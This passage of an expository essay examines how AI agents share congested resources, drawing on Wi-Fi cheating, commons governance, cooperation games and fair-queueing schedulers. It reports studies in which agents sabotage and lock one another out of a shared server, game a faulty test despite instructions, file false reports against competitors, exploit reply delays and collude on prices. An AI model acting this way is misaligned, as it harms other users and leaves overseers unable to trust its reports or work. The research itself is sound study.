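| 7 | 0.140 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0 | 0 |

The stations enforce this penalty by jamming, or transmitting over the cheater's messages so that its receiver can't read them. If a cheater gets five times another station's throughput for 20 seconds, the other station jams it for the next 80 seconds, so that both average the same throughput over the 100 seconds.

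Čagalj and colleagues simulated 20 stations. Ten followed the ordinary Wi-Fi rules, and the other ten were cheaters that kept fixed windows and punished one another by jamming. When nine of the cheaters used a window of 30, the most efficient size for the group, the tenth also did best at 30. When the tenth kept a window of 10 despite the jamming, it got 7,650 bytes per second and the other nine got 7,826. When it responded to jamming by enlarging its window, it got 11,577 and the others got 11,448. Keeping the window at 10 therefore reduced the other nine cheaters' throughput by about a third.

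Stations that followed the ordinary rules got only 2,318 bytes per second even in the better case. The penalty protected the cheaters from one another but did little for honest stations. Čagalj and colleagues accept this and speculate that every station would eventually join the cheaters, whose agreed window is at least as efficient as ordinary Wi-Fi.

### Retaliation that winds down

Jamming requires abilities that ordinary Wi-Fi devices lack, so Banchs and colleagues have honest stations retaliate by shrinking their own contention windows. About ten times a second, each station compares its throughput with everyone else's and adjusts τ, its chance of sending in a slot:

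new τ = old τ + γ × (sum of the other stations' leads − F).

A station's lead is how much more throughput it gets than the station doing the calculation, and γ sets the strength of the reaction. The leads make a disadvantaged station send more often, which takes capacity from the cheater. F pulls the station back towards the most efficient setting. When a station sends more often than is efficient, F equals the network's total lost throughput divided by the number of stations.

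If one station keeps cheating, the honest stations stop adjusting when the cheater gets F more than each of them. Suppose ten stations could get 1 megabit per second each, and retaliation has cut the total from 10 to 9. F is then 0.1. The honest stations get 0.89 each and the cheater gets 0.99, slightly less than it would get by cooperating. Banchs and colleagues prove that a lone station can't get more than its cooperative share in the long run, even if it keeps changing its behaviour.

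The reaction can be too weak or too strong. In a simulation with ten stations, one station cut its window to 2 and stopped benefiting within a few tens of seconds. With a reaction ten times weaker, the cheater was still getting about 1 megabit per second extra after five minutes. In a separate test with a reaction ten times stronger than the recommended one, the windows swung wildly.

Banchs and colleagues also ran the scheme on three laptops, with two sending to the third. When both senders used it, they got 14.91 and 14.92 megabits per second. When one kept its window at 2, it got 14.51 and the honest sender got 12.44. Cheating reduced the cheater's throughput by 3 percent and the honest sender's by 17 percent. A sender that adjusts to maximise its throughput has a small reason to stop cheating, but a faulty device that never adjusts can go on harming its neighbours.

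### When peers punish by mistake

A peer sees only part of what happens on a network and can mistake bad luck for greed. Banchs and colleagues compared their scheme with an earlier one, CRISP, by subjecting one of 15 stations to a single second of transmission errors. Under CRISP, the affected station treated the errors as cheating by the others and cut its window to 2. The others responded by cutting theirs to 2 and then to 1. Total throughput fell almost to zero and stayed there for the rest of the 300-second simulation, although no station had cheated. Under the newer scheme, the affected station also retaliated briefly, but the network soon recovered.

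Even accurate retaliation can waste network capacity. In *MAC Layer Misbehavior Effectiveness and Collective Aggressive Reaction Approach*, Giri and Jaggi simulated nine senders, one of which cheated by drawing its waiting times from a range one-twentieth the usual size. The cheater's throughput rose from about 145 to 471 kilobits per second, and each honest sender's fell to about 107. They propose that honest stations copy the cheater's behaviour exactly. This made the shares almost equal, but it lowered total throughput, especially on busy networks. Giri and Jaggi recommend reacting only when traffic is heavy and the cheating is fairly aggressive, since a cheater gains little otherwise.

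Peers may also leave punishment to others. This problem is mild on Wi-Fi, where a station that retaliates by shrinking its window gains throughput for itself. An AI agent that collects evidence against another agent, however, delays its own task, while every user shares the benefit. Agents may also punish the wrong peers. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the more generous contributors to a common fund.

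An experiment by Anthropic shows how quickly AI agents can start to fight when none has broken a rule. Three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised some of their programs and tried to lock one another out of the server. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, agents recognized that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene.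 Some Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers accepted the result.

Mythos 5 agents had a high truce rate, but Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. The agents were fighting over whose version of the program would run, not over capacity, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would attack each other over a slow queue. It does show that an agent can mistake an innocent conflict for hostility and do real damage before it learns otherwise. Agents that share a job queue are just as likely to lack the facts about one another.

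### Punishment by the operator

The operator of a bottleneck is usually better placed to punish. It sees all the requests and can delay or refuse the greedy agent's without affecting anyone else's. It can also make penalties proportionate and hear complaints about mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives another reason for central enforcement: agents designed to respect a shared resource soon lose out to agents that don't.

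When an operator punishes agents, a badly chosen threshold affects every user at once, whereas a single peer's mistake may stay local. The operator may also have a commercial reason to punish a competitor's agents more harshly. Some shared resources have no operator, such as a radio channel used by devices that communicate directly with one another.

Graduated penalties limit the damage from mistakes. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, discuss penalties for agents that secretly cooperate, and most of these would suit greedy agents too. A platform could lower an agent's trust score, remove some of its tools, or move it to a separate, more closely monitored group. Repeat offenders would face temporary exclusion, then a permanent ban. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties can make agents too cautious. On a shared service,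 an agent that fears a mistaken penalty might leave free capacity unused.

In *Deliberative Curation*, Steven Johnson (2026) proposes a similar ladder for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, running from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. Agents that seem broken would instead be quarantined, which limits their influence without adding to their record. Errors suggest a fault if they are random, but intent if they are consistently biased. The quarantine has a time limit because reviewing the work of agents that stay broken would waste resources. Johnson simulated other parts of the system with 100 agents but never triggered the sanctions, so their effect is unknown.

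### An agent that bears no cost itself

A penalty deters only someone who cares about it and can change their behaviour. In Wi-Fi models, the station that cheats is also the one that loses throughput. With AI agents, one party can cheat while another bears the penalty. The agent chooses to retry early, its principal waits longer or pays the fine, and the developer decides how the next version of the model will behave.

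Many agents keep no memory between sessions. Johnson points out that such an agent may not know about an earlier penalty, so the system has to enforce the restriction. Even when a lower rate limit doesn't deter the agent, it helps other users by capping what the agent can take.

An agent can respond to a penalty within a single task if it learns of the penalty in time. For example, an agent that wants to finish quickly has a reason to wait if it is told, when refused, that each early retry doubles the wait. Penalties can also work during training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to collude on high prices. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced this collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. A language model in ordinary use does not normally learn from each refusal in this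 way, so its developer would have to include such cases in training.

A penalized agent is also easy to replace. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could change a sanctioned model slightly and deploy it as a new one with a clean record. The penalty can't exceed the cost of starting again, because a principal would abandon the old identity rather than pay more. If a breach gains $2 and the operator detects one in four, the penalty has to exceed $8. With free accounts, the real penalty may be close to zero, whatever penalty the terms of service list. A refundable deposit of $10 would be enough, though it would also burden honest newcomers.

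These problems are good reasons to penalise the principal. The principal benefits from the extra capacity, can choose or restrict its agents, and usually can't take on a new identity as easily as an agent can. Johnson proposes notifying an agent's operator once sanctions reach a higher level, so that the operator can pause and repair the agent. Idowu and colleagues raise the objection that sanctions may unfairly punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed.

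Treating the removal of the gain separately from punishment answers much of this objection. If an agent has jumped a queue, the operator can return it to its proper place without proving that the principal did anything wrong. In the Melbourne gym story, that would mean giving the stranger their place back. A further penalty makes sense if the principal ordered the breach, or learned of it and let the agent continue. If the model itself causes the same breach for thousands of principals, fining each of them is a slow way to put pressure on the developer.

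## How a norm of yielding holds or breaks down among AI agents

Programs on a shared service usually yield without anyone weighing penalties. They wait when the server signals them to. How long this lasts depends partly on whether the waiting is a habit, a norm or the result of an enforced limit.

A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, backed by some response when somebody breaches it. If every agent on a model interface waits out the Retry-After time only because a popular software library does so by default, that is a habit, and the library's next version could end it without anyone objecting. It becomes a norm once the agents or their principals expect one another to wait and react to an agent that doesn't, for instance by reporting it or by ceasing to wait themselves. A limit built into the server works without any such expectation, because an agent gains nothing by sending an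 early request that the server will discard. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the older terms "regimentation" for making a forbidden act impossible and "enforcement" for detecting and punishing it.

### Three conditions for a lasting commons

In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom published a list of conditions common to communities that had kept shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems going for generations. Three of these conditions are directly relevant to AI agents.

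Clear boundaries establish who may use the resource and how much each may take. Accounts and quotas set these limits on a model interface, though users can get around them if new accounts are easy to create. Most open websites have hardly any such limits. Monitoring means somebody checks both the resource and its users. Farmers on an irrigation canal can see a neighbour open a gate out of turn, but an agent on a crowded interface notices only that its replies are slow. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated breaches, so that a single mistake brings only a light penalty. Johnson based the ladder of penalties for AI agents on graduated sanctions, and also proposes publishing the rules and each agent's current status where agents and their operators can look them up.

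The shared energy reserve that the agents drained had a clear boundary, since only four agents could draw on it, but they had no way to monitor, sanction or talk to one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Ostrom's finding that depletion is not inevitable where communities have such arrangements.

### Selfish assistants win in large groups

Willis and colleagues tested whether restraint survives without any of these arrangements. Their agents were anonymous, could not communicate, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They played three games of 20 rounds each:

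- In the public goods game, a cooperator gives up one point, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, every player gets two points if at least half the group cooperates, and each player who doesn't cooperate keeps one extra point either way.
- In the common pool game, a selfish player takes twice as much as a restrained one from a stock that regrows. If everyone is selfish in a single round, the stock is gone for good.

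Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for a "collective" attitude and 512 for a "selfish" one, for a total of 9,216. As intended, the collective strategies cooperated more often, in 33 to 91 percent of the test situations depending on the model and game, compared with 8 to 28 percent for the selfish ones.

The researchers first mixed each model's selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Welfare fell as the selfish share grew, but the models failed under different conditions. Selfish GPT strategies brought the public goods game close to the worst possible result, while Gemini's still cooperated enough to do well. In the common pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but a group of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when all of its strategies were collective. A principal who asks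 for a considerate agent may therefore get one whose strategy works poorly in large groups.

They then simulated 512 users who could copy one another. Each user had a model and an attitude, and played four games in randomly drawn groups. The user then compared results with one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^−(peer's reward − own reward)),

where rewards run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one who did better by 0.2 about 55 percent of the time. Success therefore tilted the copying only slightly, but the simulation repeated it 2,000 times. Welfare efficiency in the table is 0 percent for the lowest total reward that a group could get and 100 percent for the highest.

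| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Even the 23 percent score is not evidence of restraint, because sixty-four players who never cooperated would score about 24 percent. In the collective risk game, the lowest total comes from a group that falls one cooperator short of the threshold, since its cooperators give up their point for nothing.

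Group size matters partly because a cooperator in a larger group gets back less of what it gives. The public goods game doubles each contributed point and divides the result equally among the group. In a group of four, the giver gets back 0.5 points and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03 and loses 0.97. Similarly, an assistant that holds back on an interface with a thousand users gets about a thousandth of the resulting relief from congestion.

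Willis and colleagues point to a second effect, group selection. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such users. These groups do very well, and others copy them. The chance that all 64 members of a large group are collective is about one in 18 quintillion, so there is practically never such a group to copy. Retaliation is also weaker in large groups. In a group of four, one selfish player makes up a third of each other member's co-players, and a strategy that stops cooperating in response hurts that player badly. In a group of 64, one selfish player barely changes the number of cooperators the others see.

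The games leave out much of what an agent on a real service can do. A real agent can choose any request rate, not just a high or a low one, and can rewrite its strategy partway through. It may also know who the others are. Willis and colleagues fixed each strategy in advance to test it exhaustively, and the users in their games switch models freely and without loyalty. The speed and extent of the slide depend on how strongly success influences copying, but larger groups carried the greater risk in every version they tried. The result is best read as a warning about large, anonymous groups with no sanctions, which many open websites have.

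### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

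Agents on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one line in the teams' instructions, which promised that any code that passed the tests agents could see would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that line, while agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 when it was removed.

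Once the record showed that a teammate had cheated, how the cheating was labeled and the reactions to it made a large difference. The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
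| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

A warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. In another experiment, a single unlabelled cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

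Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds, but where they posted warnings, it ended at 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents.

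The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent.

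Taking too much capacity resembles this cheating in that an agent has a clear rule, gains by breaking it, and sees that others have broken it successfully. A server that answers early retries gives them something very like an "accepted" label, and an agent that finds a loop that retries early in a shared code repository may well reuse it. An operator who announces waiting times would be wise to refuse early requests consistently.

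Vaid's experiment differs from competition for shared resources in other ways. The cheaters took nothing from anyone, so they were not greedy in the sense used here, and their gain didn't shrink as more agents joined in. Honest agents in the experiment could not pass at all, whereas an agent that waits its turn for a resource usually just finishes later. The teammate's cheat also supplied working code, but an agent doesn't need a demonstration to retry sooner. Agents with different principals rarely see one another's code, so the experiment is stronger evidence about teams that share one company's access key than about unrelated agents on a public service.

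### Talk, votes and restitution

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the first widely used test of whether language models can manage a commons by themselves. GovSim has three shared resources that follow the same arithmetic. One is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, shared by five agents. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

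GPT-4o did best of the models available in 2024, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Most of the others never did. Communication cut overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3 percent, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Adding a request to the prompt that agents consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization, helped considerably. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which tells the agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the largest sustainable catch. The agent therefore received a moral argument and did not have to calculate the limit itself. An operator could similarly publish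 the request rate at which a service starts to slow down.

Later work found that talking was not enough to stop a determined outsider. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study of a similar fishery, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure, though two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained it by conversation alone. When the group could vote to return an agent's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. Returning the catch repairs the harm and removes the gain, but used computing time cannot be returned. The nearest equivalent is to deduct the same amount from the agent's next allowance.

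Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write their own laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, or 35 for the group. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, self-government raised the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the supply fell to 28 units, self-government raised the share only from zero to 2.5 percent. The agents often proposed to remove a named member but passed only 1.6 percent of such proposals. A shared treasury of 100 units at the start raised survival to 27.5 percent.

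The same arithmetic applies to a computing service. If five agents each need seven units of capacity and the service has 28, no norm of yielding can satisfy them all. At least one agent has to go without unless someone adds capacity.

Agents also seem reluctant to write sanctions against themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside optimization program found by trial and error. In a public goods game, the program found a rule instructing agents to spend a token to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10. One group of agents instead agreed that each player would contribute at least 1 percent of their wealth and that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, although the simulation had no way to make such deductions.

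Giving agents the power to punish does not guarantee that a norm will hold, and language models use that power differently from people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents contribute up to 20 tokens a round and choose whether to join a group with sanctions. A member could pay one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average with almost no punishment, while o1-mini, an early model trained for step-by-step reasoning, contributed 5.4. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, adding a punishment stage lowered contributions. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction made no difference, so the agents were apparently deterred by its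 cost.

### False reports and reputation

If agents are poor at punishing breaches, they might still report them to an operator who can punish the offender. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when some agents abuse the power to report. The agents competed for attention on social media, for chatbot users, or for fish in a shared lake, under written rules for each setting. A successful report removed the accused agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

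Half the agents were bad. Some of these ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and others were prompted to win by any means. When every report led to removal, bad agents in the first two settings filed false reports against their competitors, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the agents trained on bad advice and code mostly reported truthfully, because overfishing by others left them fewer fish. The agents prompted to win filed so many false reports there that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

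Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. In the first, Checked, a small language model examines each accused agent's recent actions before removing it. Backfire also removes the reporter if the check finds the report false, which punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. The other two, RepVote and EscRepVote, give every reporter a reputation. In RepVote it is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed and f the number that it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. The mechanism adds up the reputations of everyone who reports the same agent and runs a check only when the sum reaches 2/3. One newcomer's report is enough, but an agent that has made a false report needs support from others.

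A liar can keep a fair reputation under RepVote by mixing in true reports. EscRepVote therefore makes each false report costlier than the last, replacing f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, the two rules compare as follows:

| False reports so far | Reputation, RepVote | True reports needed to get back to 2/3 | Reputation, EscRepVote | True reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
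| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

To score a mechanism, the researchers compared how many violators and how many compliant agents it removed over time. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With the badly trained agents, the scores were:

| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
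| Every report leads to removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and scored at least 1.77 in all 12. Backfire did better against agents explicitly ordered to abuse the reports, because an agent that lied risked being removed itself.

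A queue for computing time would probably encourage false reports, because removing any competitor, honest or not, shortens the wait. The mechanism also assumes that agents keep their identities. An agent that can open a new account after one false report returns to 2/3 immediately, without making the six true reports otherwise needed. Ye and Steinhardt did not let agents leave and return, and they tested no penalty milder than removal.

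### Slow replies invite exploitation

Retaliation deters greed in a repeated game only if it comes soon enough. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, tested this with pairs of agents running on GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4. For 60 seconds, each agent chose every second whether to cooperate. Each earned 3 points a second if both cooperated and 1 if neither did, and an agent that defected while its partner cooperated earned 5. Each change of strategy took effect after a delay, which the researchers varied from zero to 20 seconds.

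A delay of 5 or 10 seconds reduced cooperation considerably. With a 5-second delay, an exploiter collects two extra points a second for at least five seconds before its partner's response takes effect. One agent interpreted its partner's lack of response as patience and defected. The prompts told agents to maximize their own reward but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to the agents being prompted to be highly agreeable. These agents tended to return to cooperation soon after defecting, and slow responses left less time for one defection to set off a chain of others. Less agreeable agents may not recover in the same way, and the study had only ten trials per condition. The effect of moderate delays is more worrying for shared services, because congestion itself slows replies, so a norm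 that depends on quick reactions may weaken just when demand is highest.

### A courteous rule for backing off

Agents can also follow a rule that needs no conversation. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing. Its framework, CA3NONY, is for simple programs that compete for resources only one can use at a time, such as radio channels.

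Suppose 16 agents share four channels. Time runs in cycles of four slots, which gives 16 turns per cycle, one for each agent. Each agent starts with a random plan to either use a particular channel or yield in each slot. When agents collide, each gives up its claim to that turn with the same fixed probability p. A yielding agent watches one channel at random and, if nobody is using it, claims that turn for later cycles. Once an agent has had a successful turn in a cycle, it leaves the other turns alone. Collisions eventually stop because agents keep the turns they have won, whereas Wi-Fi stations continually draw new waiting times.

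Danassis and Faltings find that when agents greatly outnumber channels, they reach agreement fastest if each agent in a collision gives way with probability p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, the value that minimizes (2 − p)/(2p(1 − p)). When two agents collide, exactly one then gives way 49 percent of the time, both do 34 percent of the time, and neither does 17 percent of the time. In simulations, the agents reached full use of the channels with perfectly equal shares, more than a hundred times faster than programs that learned by trial and error.

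Courtesy alone would break down against a bully, an agent that never gives way and keeps its turn once the others have backed off. The framework therefore adds monitors, such as a Wi-Fi access point, that count each agent's successes and punish any agent that takes more than one turn per cycle. Danassis and Faltings prove that, under this quota, a sufficiently patient agent can gain almost nothing by being discourteous.

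In the paper's own figures, the results depend heavily on how patient the agents are. With 1 point gained for a success, 1 point lost for a collision, and each step worth 1 percent less than the one before, 16 agents on four channels averaged 15.6 points. With 256 agents on 16 channels, the average was −23, worse than the zero an agent would get by never trying, because the early collisions outweighed the later turns. When agents did not mind waiting through an initial period, the average rose to more than 4,000. The rule suits AI agents that share a machine for days better than those that need it for a minute.

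### Restraint from within and from outside

A developer or principal can try to make an agent restrained through training or instructions, or an operator can set incentives that favor restraint whatever the agent's disposition. Instructions have a mixed record. They restrained most of Vaid's agents until a teammate's cheat appeared, after which they restrained hardly any on most models. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence of framing could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Another sentence could presumably undo restraint instilled this way.

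In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare a written prohibition with outside enforcement. Pairs of agents ran competing firms and tended to divide the market between them. Prohibiting this in the prompt did not reliably help. When a program checked the market's results against published rules and imposed the stated sanctions, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 percent. This shows that outside enforcement can change what agents do, but the offence was cooperation between competitors, so it does not show that enforcement makes agents yield.

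There is less evidence on training, because none of these experiments trained a model to give up capacity. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's tests suggest that a model can resist a bad example, though Vaid did not establish which part of its training was responsible. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents show that training on unrelated material can also make a model break rules it has just read.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that training and prompting depend on developers and users wanting a considerate agent. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, users who wanted one did worse in large groups and gradually switched away from considerate agents. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games that reward selfishness, and all of them acted selfishly when they met only once. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less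 when partners kept changing, as they do on a public service. The two most effective arrangements let agents sign contracts to pay one another depending on what each did, or hand their decisions to a mediator that acted according to how many others had done the same. When the researchers let successful strategies spread under these arrangements, cooperation increased. The same process had eliminated cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups, where nothing rewarded it.

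For large groups of strangers, the evidence for outside enforcement is therefore stronger than the evidence for instilled restraint, although nearly all the evidence for enforcement comes from simulations in which every agent has one fixed identity. Instilled restraint matters most where an operator can't see that an agent has broken the norm or can't tell which agent did. An agent that releases a machine it has stopped using, or slows down on a small website that has no accounts, does so only because its developer or principal instilled that restraint.

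## Schedulers that stop greedy agents from gaining

A scheduler is the program that decides whose request is handled next at a bottleneck. It can stop agents from gaining through greed by giving each principal a set share of the capacity, however often that principal's agents ask. An agent that floods the service then only lengthens its own queue, so the operator doesn't have to detect greedy agents, punish them or trust them to yield.

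### One queue per sender

In the 1980s, the switches that passed packets between networks usually handled them first come, first served. *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) pointed out that this gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets. Nagle compared such senders to telephones that rapidly redial failed calls, which Brazil had banned. Appeals to cooperate tend to break down as the number of users grows, and orders tend to fail when good behaviour is hard to define. Nagle preferred to change the rules so that senders would benefit from behaving well.

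In Nagle's design, the switch keeps a separate queue for each source computer and takes one packet from each queue in turn, skipping the empty ones. A computer that sends faster gets no extra turns. A computer's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting, so that it never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. A computer that sends far too much delays its own packets until they expire, and none of them gets through.

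The same change would remove the reward for rapid polling. In the earlier example of ten agents competing for places on a busy machine, one agent got about 53 percent of the places by asking every second while the others asked every ten seconds. If the machine kept a list of waiting agents and served them in turn, each would get 10 percent, however often it asked.

Taking turns by packet is unfair if packets differ in length. A sender with 1,000-bit packets gets ten times the capacity of one with 100-bit packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, corrected this by imitating an ideal switch that sends one bit from each queue per round. Each packet gets a start number S and a finish number F:

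S = max(F of the sender's previous packet, R) and F = S + P,

where P is the packet's length in bits and R is the number of rounds that the ideal switch would have completed when the packet arrives. The real switch always sends the packet with the lowest finish number next. If both senders start at round 0, the long packets have finish numbers of 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and the short ones have 100, 200, 300. The switch therefore sends about ten short packets for each long one, and each sender gets half the capacity. The maximum in the formula keeps a sender from saving up turns while it is idle.

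Demers and colleagues simulated a source that sent data at twice the speed of the outgoing line. Under first-come, first-served scheduling, a file transfer and an interactive session on the same line got almost nothing. Under fair queueing, both got their fair share. The flooding source got much less than its share, because the switch counted that source's dropped packets as part of its use.

Another simulation showed that fair queueing can reward senders that slow down during congestion. Two file transfers used Jacobson and Karels' congestion control, and two used a cruder rule that did not adapt to congestion. The crude pair got more capacity under first come, first served, but the adaptive pair got more under fair queueing. Senders still have to slow down under fair queueing. When six crude senders overloaded a line that used it, the line carried 12 percent less useful data than it could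 have, partly because the senders kept retransmitting dropped packets.

### Max-min sharing

Fair queueing aims for a max-min fair allocation, in which no user gets more than it asks for and the smallest share is as large as possible. These conditions must also hold for the remaining users and capacity once the user with the smallest share is set aside.

Suppose a service has a capacity of 12, and users A, B and C want 2, 4 and 10. An equal split would give each user 4. A needs only 2, which leaves 10 for B and C, or 5 each. B needs only 4, so C gets the remaining 6. If C asks for 20 instead of 10, it still gets 6. If the service instead divided its capacity in proportion to requests, C could raise its share from 7.5 to 9.2 by asking for 20.

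C can still gain by posing as several users:

| C appears as | A gets | B gets | C gets in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user asking for 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One user asking for 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two users | 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Four users | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten users | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With two identities, C raises its share from 6 to 6.67 and cuts B's from 4 to 3.33. With ten identities, C gets its full demand, and even A, which asked for very little, loses half its share.

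Demers and colleagues found a weakness in every definition of a user they considered. If each source computer counts as one user, a busy file server gets too little capacity. If each program counts as one, people have a reason to run several. If each receiver counts as one, a malicious source can use up a victim's share by sending it unwanted data. They chose to treat each pair of source and destination as a user, although a malicious source could then take capacity from others by sending packets to many destinations. They also showed how to give some users larger shares, but called the politics of assigning them "the truly vexing problem".

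### How selfish senders settle

A fair scheduler also changes how much selfish users choose to send. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* analyses a single shared switch where packets arrive at random. Each sender wants a high sending rate and a short queue, and adjusts its own rate accordingly.

Let r be a sender's rate as a fraction of the switch's capacity, R the total for all senders, and c the average number of the sender's packets at the switch. If the switch serves packets first come, first served, then c = r/(1 − R). Suppose a small sender uses 0.2 of the capacity and a large one uses 0.3. The small sender then has 0.4 packets at the switch on average. If the large sender raises its rate to 0.7, the small sender's average rises to 2, even though its own rate is unchanged.

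Shenker compared this with Fair Share, which gives the highest priority to everyone's traffic up to the rate of the smallest sender, the next priority to the slice up to the rate of the second smallest, and so on. In the example, the small sender has 0.33 packets at the switch whether the large one uses 0.3 or 0.7, because the large sender's extra traffic has a lower priority and delays only itself.

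Selfish senders therefore have less reason to send too much. Suppose ten identical senders each want to maximize r − c/4. The equilibria work out as follows:

| | First come, first served | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each sender's rate | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| Total load | 69% | 50% |
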